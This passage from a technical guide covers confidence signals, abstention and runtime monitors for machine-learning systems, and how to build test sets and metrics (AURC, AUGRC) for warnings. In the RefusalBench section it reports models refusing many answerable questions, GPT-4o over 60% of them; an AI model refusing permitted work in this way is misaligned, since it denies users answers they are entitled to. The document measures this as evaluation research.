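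In the fourth phase, the researchers told each model to abstain if its confidence was below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but they didn't switch from answering to abstaining at the stated value. When its calibrated confidence was 80%, GPT-4o already abstained half the time at a stated threshold of about 46%. Gemma hardly responded to the original prompt, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that worked best. The models that Wang and colleagues tested barely reacted to a penalty for wrong answers, possibly because a model given only the penalty has to work out the threshold itself.

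Verbal and calibrated confidence had a correlation of only 0.32 to 0.43. Both helped predict abstention in all four models, even though verbal confidence was worse at identifying wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60 compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for calibrated confidence. The models' abstentions therefore depended partly on a signal that was only slightly better than chance at finding errors. A designer with access to token probabilities should test whether a threshold on them works better than the model's own "I don't know".

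### Comparing the signals on recent models

Yang and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on deciding whether to solve a mathematics problem or hand it over, and compared several signals on the same problems. They used macro F1, which averages performance on the two decisions, so a model can't score well by always choosing the more common one.

| Signal | When it is available | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best untrained signal from the question alone | Before answering | 0.57 |
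| Lowest token probability | After one answer | 0.76 |
| Semantic entropy | After five answers | 0.75 |
| Self-consistency | After five answers | 0.78 |
| Self-assessment trained by reinforcement learning | Before answering | 0.80 |

The lowest token probability did about as well as semantic entropy with roughly a fifth as much generation, so anyone considering repeated sampling should first check how much it improves on that simple signal. The trained self-assessment used only about 151 tokens per question, but training a model to judge itself can harm its performance. Training the same model to output only the label "solve" or "delegate" left it with 13% of its original performance on the mathematics problems, while reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct decisions, left its performance intact.

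Ghosh and colleagues compared agreement, probes and verbal confidence on 842 questions. They measured resolution, which is higher when accuracy differs more between confidence levels. Agreement scored 0.064, probes 0.052 and verbal confidence 0.032. But the probes learned to predict disagreement between samples, so a probe trained on right and wrong answers might have done better.

The results for probes vary more. Probes in Tan and colleagues' tests scored above 0.85 on errors that varied. A probe that Kumaran and colleagues trained to predict right answers from Gemma's activations reached only 0.59, slightly below the score for calibrated confidence. Its score may be lower partly because it read the activations just before the model answered, and partly because the questions were different. Neither result shows how well a probe would work on another model or task.

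Nearly all these comparisons use open models with fewer than 100 billion parameters, because researchers can inspect their activations. The comparisons therefore don't show which signal works best for the largest commercial models of 2026. The pilot test of GPT-6 Luna in *Commit or Abstain?* suggests that verbal confidence can still be useful for those models.

### Monitors of the input and the model

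Some warnings depend on whether the system should handle the input at all. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of monitor, which the forklift from the previous section can illustrate.

An operating-conditions monitor checks current conditions against rules that people wrote in advance, such as a minimum light level or a maximum speed. It often uses sensors other than a camera, because a camera image may not show how fast a forklift is moving. Since the rules are explicit, an engineer can verify them.

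A training-distribution monitor checks whether an input resembles the training data. A simple version measures properties such as the brightness and colour saturation of each training image, then warns if a new image falls outside the range that covers nearly all of them. Dario and colleagues restrict this category to monitors that examine only the input. If a monitor also examines the model's activations, either an unusual image or the model's misreading of an ordinary one could trigger the warning.

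A model-scope monitor detects signs that a particular model is failing. One version records the range of activations during correct detections and warns when new activations fall outside it. Confidence scores, P(True), probes, and disagreement between samples are also model-scope signals, because they all depend on what the model did with the input.

Designers can't assume that training data match the specified conditions. When Dario and colleagues built all three monitors for software that finds runways in images, about 36% of the training images were outside the specified range of landing approaches.

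An unusual input may still produce a correct output. A forklift camera might detect a person in a costume that never appeared in its training data, yet miss someone in ordinary work clothes. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, therefore recommend judging monitors by the wrong outputs they catch. Suppose the software fails on 20 of 100 unusual images and 30 of 900 ordinary ones. A monitor that flagged every unusual image and no others would catch only 20 of the 50 failures, and 80 of its 100 warnings would be false alarms.

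The choice of signal also depends on the kind of unusual input. In an example from Ferreira and colleagues, a dog crosses the road in front of software that has no category for dogs, so the software cannot label it correctly. Fog or a noisy sensor makes recognition harder, but the software can still give a correct answer. An attacker can also alter an image so that the model fails with high confidence, and general-purpose monitors are likely to miss this kind of failure.

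Monitoring for unusual inputs is still worthwhile because testers have little evidence of how the system or its other warning signals behave on them. A probe trained on data from a bright warehouse may stop working in a dark one, just when the camera software starts to fail. The two types of monitor that don't depend on the model can also raise an alarm before the model produces any output.

### Matching the signal to the requirement

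The requirements from the previous section rule out some options. The forklift has 0.3 seconds to issue a warning, which leaves little time for repeated computation, so operating rules and a fast model-scope monitor are better candidates. The insurance assistant has more time. Drawing five samples for each of its 400 daily questions means generating 2,000 answers a day, which may be affordable. But if the model misreads an exclusion the same way every time, the five samples will agree and the error won't show, so the insurer should also check each answer against the text of the policy.

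| Signal | Access needed | Extra cost | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class or token probability | Output probabilities | Almost none | Confident errors; doubt about wording can also hide doubt about facts |
| P(True) | Output probabilities | One short query | False beliefs that the model also holds when it checks itself |
| Verbal confidence | Text only | A few tokens or one query | Errors with high stated confidence; results change with the prompt |
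| Self-consistency or semantic entropy | Text only | Several full answers, plus comparisons for semantic entropy | Errors that every sample repeats |
| Activation probe | Model internals and labelled answers | Training, then almost none | Errors on topics unlike its training questions |
| Separate verifier | The answer and a second model | At least one pass through the second model | Errors that both models make |
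| Retrieval check | The answer and a document collection | A search and a comparison | Errors that the documents share or don't cover |
| Operating-conditions monitor | Input and often extra sensors | Very low | Failures within the specified conditions |
| Training-distribution monitor | Input and training data | Low for simple image measures | Failures on ordinary inputs |
| Model-scope monitor based on activation ranges | Model internals and correct outputs | Low | Failures whose activations look normal |

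## Building a test set for warnings

### Freezing the answers and splitting the data

The tester runs the system once on every test input and saves each output with its signal value before applying any threshold. Every version of the warning is then tested on these saved outputs. Rerunning the system after each change to the warning could also change the answers, so silent failures could fall because the answers improved, not because the warnings did. *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) likewise keeps a model fixed while estimating its error rate.

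Freezing the answers is harder when the model decides whether to abstain, because a prompt that permits abstention can also change the answers. Kumaran and colleagues ran the questions twice, first without the option to abstain and then with it. Comparing the two runs shows roughly which answers the abstentions replaced, although the model might have answered differently the second time.

The tester then splits the saved outputs into three parts. The first is for fitting the signal, for instance by training a probe, the second is for setting the threshold, and the third is only for measuring the final result. A threshold chosen on the final test data will fit chance patterns in those data, so the system will look better than it is.

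Choosing a cut-off on the same answers used to test it can inflate the result. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) give an idea of how much in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. They scored answers by their similarity to a reference answer and looked for the cut-off that best matched human labels, measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For one word-overlap score, kappa was 0.40 when they chose the cut-off on the test answers and 0.35 when they chose it on different ones. In another case there was no difference. A probe has far more adjustable numbers than a single cut-off, so testing it on its own training data can inflate the result much more.

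Questions about the same document belong in the same part of the dataset. Otherwise a probe can learn that one insurance policy is confusing and score better on the final test by recognising it. For this reason, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) kept each reference text in one part in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*.

### How many failures the test contains

A sample of 1,000 outputs with a 2% error rate contains about 20 failures. The detection rate depends only on those 20, so each one moves it by five percentage points. If the true detection rate is 80%, the measured rate will typically be off by about 9 points by chance. The false alarm rate comes from the other 980 outputs and will typically be off by only about 1 point. With 100 failures, the typical error in the detection rate falls to 4 points, but finding that many by random sampling means labelling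 about 5,000 outputs. The number of failures also limits how tight any later confidence bound can be.

### Oversampling suspected failures

A tester can find more failures with the same number of labels by labeling mostly outputs that look suspicious, such as those where a second model gave a different answer. This overrepresents suspicious outputs in the sample, so the tester has to weight the results to correct for it.

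Suppose a second model disagrees with 1,000 of 10,000 saved outputs, and the tester can afford to label 1,000 in total.

| | Second model disagrees | Second model agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Saved outputs | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Labelled at random | 400 | 600 |
| Weight of each labelled output | 1,000/400 = 2.5 | 9,000/600 = 15 |
| Failures found | 64 | 3 |
| Failures found that carry a warning | 56 | 0 |
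| Estimated failures among all saved outputs | 64 × 2.5 = 160 | 3 × 15 = 45 |
| Estimated failures with a warning | 56 × 2.5 = 140 | 0 |

The estimated failure rate is 205/10,000, or about 2%, and the estimated detection rate is 140/205, or 68%. Without the weights, the figures would be 6.7% and 84%, which would understate the system's accuracy and overstate the share of failures its warnings catch. The same weights apply to the false alarm rate.

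The tester now has 67 failures instead of the 20 or so in a random sample, but the estimated detection rate is not three times as certain. Each of the three failures in the second column counts for 15, so a warning on one of them would have raised the estimate from 68% to 76%. Selection helps least when it finds the same errors as the warnings, because the failures that the warnings miss then stay in the group with few labels. A tester should therefore select suspicious outputs using something other than the signal under test.

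Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, also vary the chance of selection within each group. If group g contains N_g of the N outputs and the tester makes n_g draws from it, the estimated failure rate is

Σ_g (N_g/N) × (1/n_g) × Σ_i z_i/(N_g q_i)

z_i is 1 if the drawn output is a failure and 0 otherwise, and q_i is the output's chance of selection in each draw. An output with twice the average chance of selection counts half as much as one with the average chance.

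They compared this method with random sampling on six datasets. For a classifier of handwritten digits that was wrong on 0.99% of images, the method cut the mean squared error of the estimate to about a ninth with 100 labels. For a credit model that was wrong on 18.9% of cases, it cut the mean squared error by only about 30% with 500 labels. Poorly chosen selection probabilities can make the estimate less accurate than random sampling would. On breast cancer data, unequal sampling did slightly worse than random sampling without groups, but better with them. These results are for estimates of the overall error rate, and estimates of the detection rate may improve less.

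*Active Testing* (2021) chose test cases by how informative they seemed, then used similar weights to correct for that choice. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, found that this method typically reduced estimation error by 25% to 50% compared with random selection. It did badly in one case, which they traced to wrong labels in the dataset. This is probably because a wrong label on a seemingly safe output creates a false failure with a very large weight. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, use another model's predictions to further reduce the number of labels needed while keeping the estimate unbiased.

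Weighting cannot correct for cases that had no chance of being selected. To find more failures for their benchmark, TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues kept only questions on which one model's answer had very little word overlap with the reference. About 35% of the resulting answers were unfaithful to their source text, but because of this filter, the figure doesn't estimate how often the models fail in general. They checked whether the filter had favoured easy errors and found that detectors performed about equally well at different levels of overlap, though they could only check this on the questions they had kept.

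### The kinds of case to include

A random sample of real questions may contain few or none of the situations where warnings matter most, so the tester has to add some deliberately. These are examples for the insurance assistant.

| Kind of case | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error on an answerable question | The policy states the excess clearly, but the model misreads it | Whether warnings match the model's own mistakes |
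| Unanswerable question | A customer asks what their premium will be in 2035 | Whether the system declines when no evidence could settle the question |
| Missing information | The search fails to return the page that gives the excess | Whether it declines when an answer exists but the supplied text lacks it |
| False premise | A customer asks for the flood limit on a policy without flood cover | Whether it checks the assumption in the question |
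| Damaged source document | A scanning error has turned a limit of £5,000 into £500 | Whether it detects bad evidence that its answer reproduces faithfully |
| Injected fault | The tester makes the search return another customer's policy | Whether warnings respond to a known fault in one component |

A good result on one kind of error is weak evidence about the others. Comparing samples for agreement may reveal an ambiguous question, but neither that nor a retrieval check is likely to catch a wrong limit in the source document. A model that always declines when a page is missing may still misread a page it has.

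Each altered case also needs an answerable counterpart, or a system that declines everything will get full marks. *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (Madhusudhan et al., 2025) scores answerable and unanswerable questions in a single table of right and wrong decisions. AbstentionBench, a collection of 20 existing datasets, covers a wider range of unanswerable questions. The tester should report results for each kind of case separately, because the mix in the test set is artificial and an average over it doesn't measure how the system performs in real use.

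Testers can inject as many faults as they need and know where each one is, but injected faults can be much easier to detect than natural ones. Chen and colleagues compared detectors on HaluEval, whose false answers come from a model told to produce them, and on three sets of natural errors. They used F1, which combines the detection rate and warning precision into one score between 0 and 1. A detector trained on labelled examples scored 0.996 on HaluEval, but 0.67 and 0.66 on the two natural sets where they could train it. Half of HaluEval's answers are false, which makes a high F1 easier to reach and explains part of the gap, but it can't explain a nearly perfect score. HaluEval's false answers also formed a visibly separate cluster when the researchers plotted the texts by similarity.

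On TRIVIA+, every detector also did worse when the source text exceeded 5,000 characters. The trained detector's F1 fell from 0.73 on texts under 1,000 characters to 0.50 on those over 5,000. A test set of short extracts would hide this weakness in an assistant that reads whole policies.

### How RefusalBench makes defective questions

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to produce many of these cases from ordinary questions. It starts with 100 questions each paired with one passage containing the answer, and another 100 each paired with ten passages, some irrelevant. Leading models had already answered them all correctly, so new mistakes should come from the alterations.

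Four language models then rewrote the questions and passages according to 176 instructions, which cover six kinds of defect at three levels of severity. For example, one original question was when the East India Company took control of India. The altered version says only "the company" and adds a sentence about the Dutch East India Company, so the question could refer to either company. Questions at the lowest severity should remain answerable, which tests for false alarms. The model being tested should refuse to answer at the other two levels.

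A case entered the benchmark only if all four models approved it. The final set contains 1,600 single-passage and 1,506 multi-passage cases. An expert checked 180 of each and accepted 93.1% of the single-passage cases and 88.3% of the multi-passage ones. Some of the starting material is also open to doubt. For example, in the passage about the East India Company, the company gained only "a foothold" in 1611, not control, so a careful model might reasonably decline even the original question.

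The tested models had to either answer or give one of six refusal codes, and a refusal counted as correct only if its code matched the defect. Claude-4-Sonnet had the best score on single-passage cases, at 73.0%, but scored 36.1% on multi-passage cases. DeepSeek-R1 had the best multi-passage score, at 47.4%.

These scores are lower than the share of defective questions that the models declined. The next table lists the two separately, using Muhamed and colleagues' averages across models.

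| Defect | One passage: refused | One passage: correct reason | Ten passages: refused | Ten passages: correct reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | 50% | 31% | 68% | 38% |
| Contradiction | 88% | 83% | 56% | 42% |
| Missing information | 89% | 88% | 43% | 29% |
| False premise | 96% | 53% | 88% | 53% |
| Source lacks the requested level of detail | 94% | 8% | 47% | 3% |
| Request for an opinion or prediction | 91% | 50% | 67% | 26% |

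When a single passage lacked the requested detail, models refused 94% of the time but usually gave "missing information" as the reason. The benchmark counts that as a wrong refusal, even though it would have protected the user from a wrong answer. The reason matters if it determines what happens next, such as whether the system asks the user to clarify or runs another search. Otherwise, the refusal rate is the better measure of the warning.

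Models refused 34% of the answerable single-passage questions and 46% of the answerable multi-passage ones. GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the defective single-passage questions, but it refused over 60% of the answerable ones. The tested models are from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may score differently. The method leaves out ordinary errors by design, because it starts with questions the models can answer.

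### Grading answers, hedges and abstentions

The grader (the person, program or model that labels the outputs) should record separately whether the content is right and whether the reply carries a warning. In "I'm not sure, but the excess is £250", the amount is either right or wrong, and the tester has to decide beforehand whether "I'm not sure" counts as a warning. A reasonable rule is to count a phrase only if it means the user shouldn't rely on this particular answer, which excludes a disclaimer printed under every answer.

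A reply such as "I can't find your excess, but most insurers charge £250" begins like an abstention, but the customer may rely on the amount. The grader should treat it as a hedged answer, because counting it as an abstention could hide an error. The grader also needs rules for clarifying questions, empty replies and technical error messages. None of these gives an answer, but a rise in error messages doesn't mean the model has become better at identifying questions it would get wrong.

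Whether a partly right answer counts as a failure depends on how failure is defined. Chen and colleagues label each sentence and give the whole answer the worst label any sentence received. Valjakka and colleagues count an answer as wrong if it adds a false detail, even when its main point is right. This strictness makes sense when users rely on every sentence. An answer that omits one part of a two-part question may be a failure or merely unhelpful, and graders need examples of both.

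These choices can change a study's conclusions, and did so in one test of whether models follow stated confidence thresholds. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) shows that choosing the grader selectively can also raise a favoured signal's ranking. The tester should therefore choose the grader before seeing how the signals perform.

### When the grader and the signal share a bias

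*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows that grading errors can distort failure AUROC in two ways. Errors unrelated to the signal add noise and tend to pull the AUROC towards 0.5, without favouring any signal. If the same property of an answer influences both the grader and the signal, the AUROC can be systematically too high or too low.

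Answer length is one such property. Confidence computed as the product of token probabilities is low for long answers, and many studies also grade by word overlap, which penalises length. Suppose the reference answer is "1932" and the model writes "It opened in 1932". All the reference's words appear in the answer, but only a quarter of the answer's words appear in the reference. ROUGE-L, a common overlap score, combines these shares into a score of 0.4, so a grader with the usual cut-off of 0.5 marks this correct answer as wrong.

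Grading errors that depend on answer length can make a useless confidence signal look good. Suppose a system gives 100 short answers and 100 long ones, and 80 in each group are right. A signal based only on length, with higher confidence for short answers, has an AUROC of 0.5. If the grader marks every long answer as a failure, the signal's AUROC rises to 0.92.

Santilli and colleagues tested eight signals with seven graders, using four models and four sets of questions. Answer length did about as well as genuine signals under graders based on word overlap or text similarity, but came last when a language model did the grading. The language-model graders agreed best with human labels for 450 answers. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) also found that many detectors did much worse when a language model replaced ROUGE as the grader.

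Language-model graders have their own biases. Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 answers and compared their labels with those from seven language models. Under one prompt, the models were to count anything unsupported by the short reference answer as an error. Under another, they were to count only contradictions and false claims. GPT-5.4 marked 144 of Mistral-7B's 147 right answers as wrong with the first prompt and 40 with the second. Its agreement with the human labels on Mistral-7B's answers rose from a kappa of 0.02 to 0.62. Claude Opus 4.7's results changed little between prompts, while Llama-3-8B did worse with the second prompt on two of its three sets of answers.

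The first prompt penalised answers for adding true details. When the researchers removed the extra material, the share of right answers marked wrong fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. Answers with extra details tend to be longer, so a badly worded prompt can bring back length bias even with a capable grader.

A signal can also look good because it comes from the same model as the grader. Chen and colleagues labelled their test answers with a language model, whose labels matched the human ones 74.9% of the time. A detector that used much the same prompt with three added examples mostly reproduced the grader's mistakes, scoring an F1 of 0.93 on the model's labels but only 0.69 on the human ones.

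### Auditing the grader

To audit a grader, two people independently label a sample of outputs under the same written rules. They should not see the grader's label, the confidence score or any separate warning mark, because each could influence their judgement. If the warning is part of the reply, someone can remove it before the two people judge the content. In a second pass, they label whether the original reply contained a warning.

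Human labels can also be wrong. After training, Chen and colleagues' annotators were right about 77% of the time individually and 89% of the time when two agreed, so the researchers brought in more annotators when the first two disagreed. In Valjakka and colleagues' audit, a second person labelled 300 of the 900 answers, and the two people's labels had a kappa of 0.81. For comparison, the best grader reached about 0.78.

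The evidence given to the grader needs checking too. In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked two postgraduates to check just over 120 claims about research papers, which took around ten hours. The two agreed on 92.5% of judgements about whether a source supported a claim. An automated grader given full papers agreed with them 87.9% of the time, and one given only search extracts agreed 81.8% of the time. An extract can omit the passage that supports a true claim. The gap is only seven or eight claims, so measuring it well would require a larger audit.

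Overall agreement can be misleading when failures are rare. Suppose a grader correctly labels 95% of failures and 95% of right outputs. Among 1,000 outputs with 20 failures, it will identify 19 of the failures but also mark 49 right outputs as failures. If the warnings have system A's true detection rate of 80% and false alarm rate of 7.8%, they will cover about 15 of the 19 real failures and 4 of the 49 false ones. The grader's errors will therefore reduce the measured detection rate from 80% to 28% (19 of 68).

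In this case, people should check all 68 outputs that the grader marked as failures, plus a random sample of those it marked as right. The tester then weights the two groups as in the oversampling example. The tester should also compare the grader's error rates on short and long answers, and on high- and low-confidence outputs. If the grader makes more mistakes on long or low-confidence answers, the tester can't use its labels to fairly compare signals that also depend on length or confidence.

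## Measuring how well a signal separates right outputs from wrong ones

Once the saved outputs have reliable labels, a tester can measure whether failures tend to get lower confidence than right outputs. The four-cell tables for systems A and B show this at only one threshold. A signal that works well at 85% coverage may work badly at 50%, so researchers usually plot the results for every threshold.

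### A curve from ten outputs

Suppose a tester sorts ten outputs from most to least confident, and the fourth and ninth are failures. The tester first sets the threshold so that all but the most confident output get a warning, then all but the top two, and so on until none get a warning.

| Outputs without a warning | Failures among them | Selective error rate | Silent failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
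| 1, 2 or 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 1 | 25% | 10% |
| 5 | 1 | 20% | 10% |
| 6 | 1 | 16.7% | 10% |
| 7 | 1 | 14.3% | 10% |
| 8 | 1 | 12.5% | 10% |
| 9 | 2 | 22.2% | 20% |
| 10 | 2 | 20% | 20% |

The risk-coverage curve plots the selective error rate against coverage. It jumps to 25% when the first failure gets through, falls as more right outputs get through, and jumps again at the second failure. The silent failure rate can only rise or stay level as coverage increases, because letting more outputs through never removes a failure.

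The failure AUROC depends only on how confidence ranks the outputs. It is the share of pairs, each made of one right output and one failure, in which the right output has the higher confidence, with ties counted as half. Eight right outputs and two failures make 16 pairs. Three right outputs rank above the failure in fourth place and seven rank above the one in ninth, so the right output has the higher confidence in 10 of the 16 pairs, and the failure AUROC is 0.625.

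The other common summaries are areas under the two curves. If R_k is the selective error rate among the k most confident of N outputs, the area under the risk-coverage curve is

AURC = (1/N) Σ R_k

*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses this average for language models. For the ten outputs, the average is 0.131. The area under the generalised risk-coverage curve, or AUGRC, uses the silent failure rate instead. Joining the points with straight lines, starting from zero, gives an area of 0.08. Lower is better on both measures. A signal that ranked the outputs at random would average 0.20 on AURC and 0.10 on AUGRC, while a perfect signal, which would rank both failures last, would score 0.031 on AURC and 0.02 on AUGRC.

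Papers compute these areas in slightly different ways. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) uses straight lines for AURC too, starts them at the first output, and divides by the width of the curve. For the ten outputs this gives 0.134 instead of 0.131, a difference large enough to reverse a close comparison between two papers.

Ties can matter far more, especially for language models that repeatedly output the same round numbers. If the five most confident outputs all had a confidence of 95%, AURC would be 0.314 if a program listed the failure among them first and 0.106 if it listed it fifth. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, avoids this problem by averaging AURC over all possible orders within a tied group, which here gives 0.186.

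### Why a few confident errors dominate AURC

The failure in fourth place contributes 0.110 of the total AURC of 0.131. It adds 1/4 to the error rate among accepted outputs when four are accepted, 1/5 when five are accepted, and so on down to 1/10 when all ten are accepted. If it were in first place, it would also add 1, 1/2 and 1/3 when one, two and three outputs are accepted, and AURC would rise from 0.131 to 0.314. AUGRC would rise only from 0.08 to 0.11, because a failure adds the same amount to the silent failure rate at every coverage that includes it.

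*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) derives the weight of each error in a very large sample. If G is the share of outputs with lower confidence than the error, its weight in AURC is −ln(1 − G). This weight is 0.69 for an error in the middle of the ranking, 4.6 at the 99th percentile and 6.9 at the 99.9th, and it has no upper limit. In AUGRC the weight is G. An error at the 99th percentile therefore counts about 6.6 times as much as one in the middle under AURC, and about twice as much under AUGRC.

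AURC penalises confident errors heavily, which makes sense if a product will answer only the few per cent of questions it is most confident about. But much of the extra penalty comes from coverage levels that few products would use. For example, if the most confident of 1,000 outputs is wrong, the selective error rate at 0.1% coverage is 100%, and AURC includes that figure in its average.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues proposed AUGRC for this reason (*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, 2024). They compared it with AURC on six image datasets, including wildlife photographs, tissue slides and house numbers, using 13 methods of scoring confidence. For each dataset, they drew 500 random resamples of the test images, ranked the methods on each resample and averaged the ranks. The top three methods changed on five of the six datasets when they used AUGRC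 instead of AURC.

AURC and AUGRC appear to disagree less in the rankings that Traub and colleagues calculated once on each full test set. On three of the six sets, the same three scores ranked highest under both measures. Some of the larger changes in rank also arose because the researchers had selected training settings separately for each measure. On one set, a score ranked seventh under AURC and second under AUGRC, but when the settings were the same, it ranked first under AURC and second under AUGRC.

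Their example from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, does not have that problem. It compares DG-Res, a score the classifier learns during training, with MCD-PE, a score computed from repeated runs with parts of the network randomly switched off. DG-Res had higher accuracy and better ranking, yet it came eighth under AURC while MCD-PE came fifth. Under AUGRC, they came third and seventh. The DG-Res classifier made 446 errors, but four very confident ones caused the first four peaks in its risk-coverage curve and added heavily to its AURC. The photographs behind the most confident errors were ambiguous or had wrong labels, so AURC may have penalised DG-Res for mistakes in the test set.

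### Estimating AURC from a small sample

AURC is harder to estimate than an ordinary average because each error's weight depends on its rank, which is uncertain. In a sample of n outputs, the largest possible weight is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, or 2.9 for ten outputs and 7.5 for 1,000, although the true weight has no upper limit. Zhou and colleagues show that the usual estimate is therefore generally biased and tends to give the most confident outputs too little weight.

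The estimate improves with more data. Zhou and colleagues prove that its error shrinks in proportion to √(ln n / n) or faster, where n is the number of outputs. Going from 100 outputs to 10,000 cuts this bound by a factor of about seven, compared with ten for an ordinary average. They also treated whole test sets of images and product reviews as the population and split them at random into batches of 8 to 1,024. As the batches grew, the usual estimate came steadily closer to the full-set value. SELE, a simpler substitute proposed by Franc and colleagues, stayed too low, and doubling it usually made it too high.

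These results assume that the outputs are independent and that conditions don't change. Twenty questions about one confusing insurance policy provide less information than twenty questions about different policies, so the real error may be larger.

### How accuracy gets into the areas

AUGRC is the probability that a randomly chosen output is a failure and gets no warning when the warning threshold is set to the confidence of another randomly chosen output.

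The second output is a failure with probability 1 − acc, where acc is the accuracy. The output that set the threshold is also a failure with probability 1 − acc, and in that case the second one has the higher confidence half the time. If the output that set the threshold is right, which has probability acc, the failure has the higher confidence with probability 1 − AUROC. Adding the two cases gives the formula that Traub and colleagues derived:

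AUGRC = (1 − AUROC)·acc·(1 − acc) + ½(1 − acc)²

For the ten outputs, this is 0.375 × 0.8 × 0.2 + ½ × 0.2² = 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.08, the same as the area under the curve.

The second term depends only on accuracy, so a system with a better signal can get a worse score. Systems C and D are invented examples.

| | Accuracy | Failure AUROC | First term | Second term | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System C | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.023 |
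| System D | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.016 | 0.020 | 0.036 |

D ranks its outputs better but has the worse AUGRC because it makes twice as many errors. AURC also depends on accuracy. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) had recommended AURC in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* because it combines ranking and accuracy. They reasoned that the goal is to avoid silent failures, which a system can do by making fewer errors or by detecting more of them.

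That argument is sound for someone choosing between complete systems, because C lets through fewer silent failures on average and may well be the better product. But a designer choosing which signal to build into a warning could draw the wrong conclusion from either area.

### Comparing signals fairly

The cleanest solution is to compare signals on identical answers. Accuracy is then the same for every signal, and AUGRC falls linearly as AUROC rises, so the two measures always rank the signals in the same order. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of selective prediction for rare diseases, confirmed this linear relationship on its own results to within 0.00001. Reporting AUGRC as well as AUROC therefore adds no independent support to such a comparison.

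This method doesn't work if producing the signal changes the model's answers. Some signals require the designer to retrain the model or run it with parts switched off, which can change which answers are right. The method also can't compare the signals of two different models.

A tester can still compare results at the same coverage. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues, 2020) advises against using the same confidence threshold for every model, because a threshold of 0.9 might leave 85% of one model's outputs unmarked and 40% of another's. It recommends rejecting the same number of outputs from each.

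If accuracy is also the same, as it is for systems A and B, the signals can be compared by counting the warnings that mark real failures. If accuracy differs, the more accurate model may have a lower selective error rate at the same coverage even if its signal is worse.

The result can also depend on which coverage the tester picks. Suppose two signals each rank the same ten outputs from most to least reliable, and two of the outputs are failures. One signal ranks the failures third and tenth, and the other ranks them sixth and seventh. Both signals have a failure AUROC of 0.625 and an AUGRC of 0.08. At 50% coverage, the first lets one failure through and the second lets none through. At 70%, the first still lets one through but the second lets both through, so the better choice depends on the coverage the product needs.

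*One Score, Two Decisions* found a possible case of this in a test of linking medical terms to database entries. One signal did better over the whole curve, while the other was 8.2 percentage points ahead at a single setting, but there were too few data to confirm either difference. *ShiftGuard* reports selective error rates at 50%, 70%, 80% and 90% coverage. Reporting several points would reveal such a reversal and makes it harder to pick only a favourable one.

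### The distance from a perfect ranking

Another remedy is to subtract the area that a perfect ranking would achieve at the same accuracy. For the ten outputs, the excess AURC is 0.131 − 0.031 = 0.100. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) uses this measure for language models.

Subtraction doesn't fully remove the effect of accuracy. A signal that ranks outputs at random has an excess AURC of about 0.095 when the model is right 90% of the time and 0.35 when it is right half the time, although it is equally useless in both cases. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) describes a further step that places the result on a scale from random to perfect. The AURC for the ten outputs is 41% of the way to perfect, and the AUGRC is 25% of the way. The rescaled AUGRC always equals 2 × AUROC − 1, so it gives the same information as AUROC.

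The ideal curve is more useful for finding where a signal falls short. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) measures the gap between real and ideal accuracy at each level of coverage. If overall accuracy is 80%, a perfect ranking would have no errors up to 80% coverage. At 90% coverage it would have to include some wrong outputs, and its accuracy would fall to 80/90, or 88.9%. The ten outputs reach 77.8% there, so the gap is 11.1 percentage points. Adding up the gaps over all levels of coverage gives the excess AURC.

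They prove an upper limit on the gap with five parts:

- Some outcomes are unpredictable, so no signal could tell which answers will be wrong.
- The model may be too limited to learn the best available answer.
- The signal may rank answers in the wrong order even when better information exists.
- A small test sample adds random error.
- Imperfect training and changed conditions add further error.

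The first part is why a designer shouldn't expect to close the gap completely. If a coin toss decides whether an answer is right, even the best possible signal can't rank the right answers above the wrong ones. The ideal curve doesn't reflect this limit because it is drawn after we know which answers were right.

Applying the same increasing function to every confidence score doesn't change the order of the outputs, or any of the curves and areas in this section. These measures therefore can't test calibration. But temperature scaling, a common adjustment that divides an image classifier's raw scores by a single number, can change the order slightly when there are more than two classes.

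Rabanser and Papernot tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, with three sizes of network. Temperature scaling improved calibration but left the gap almost unchanged, while averaging five separately trained networks reduced it most. The gap widened when the researchers corrupted images and when they tested a cancer detector on slides from a different hospital.

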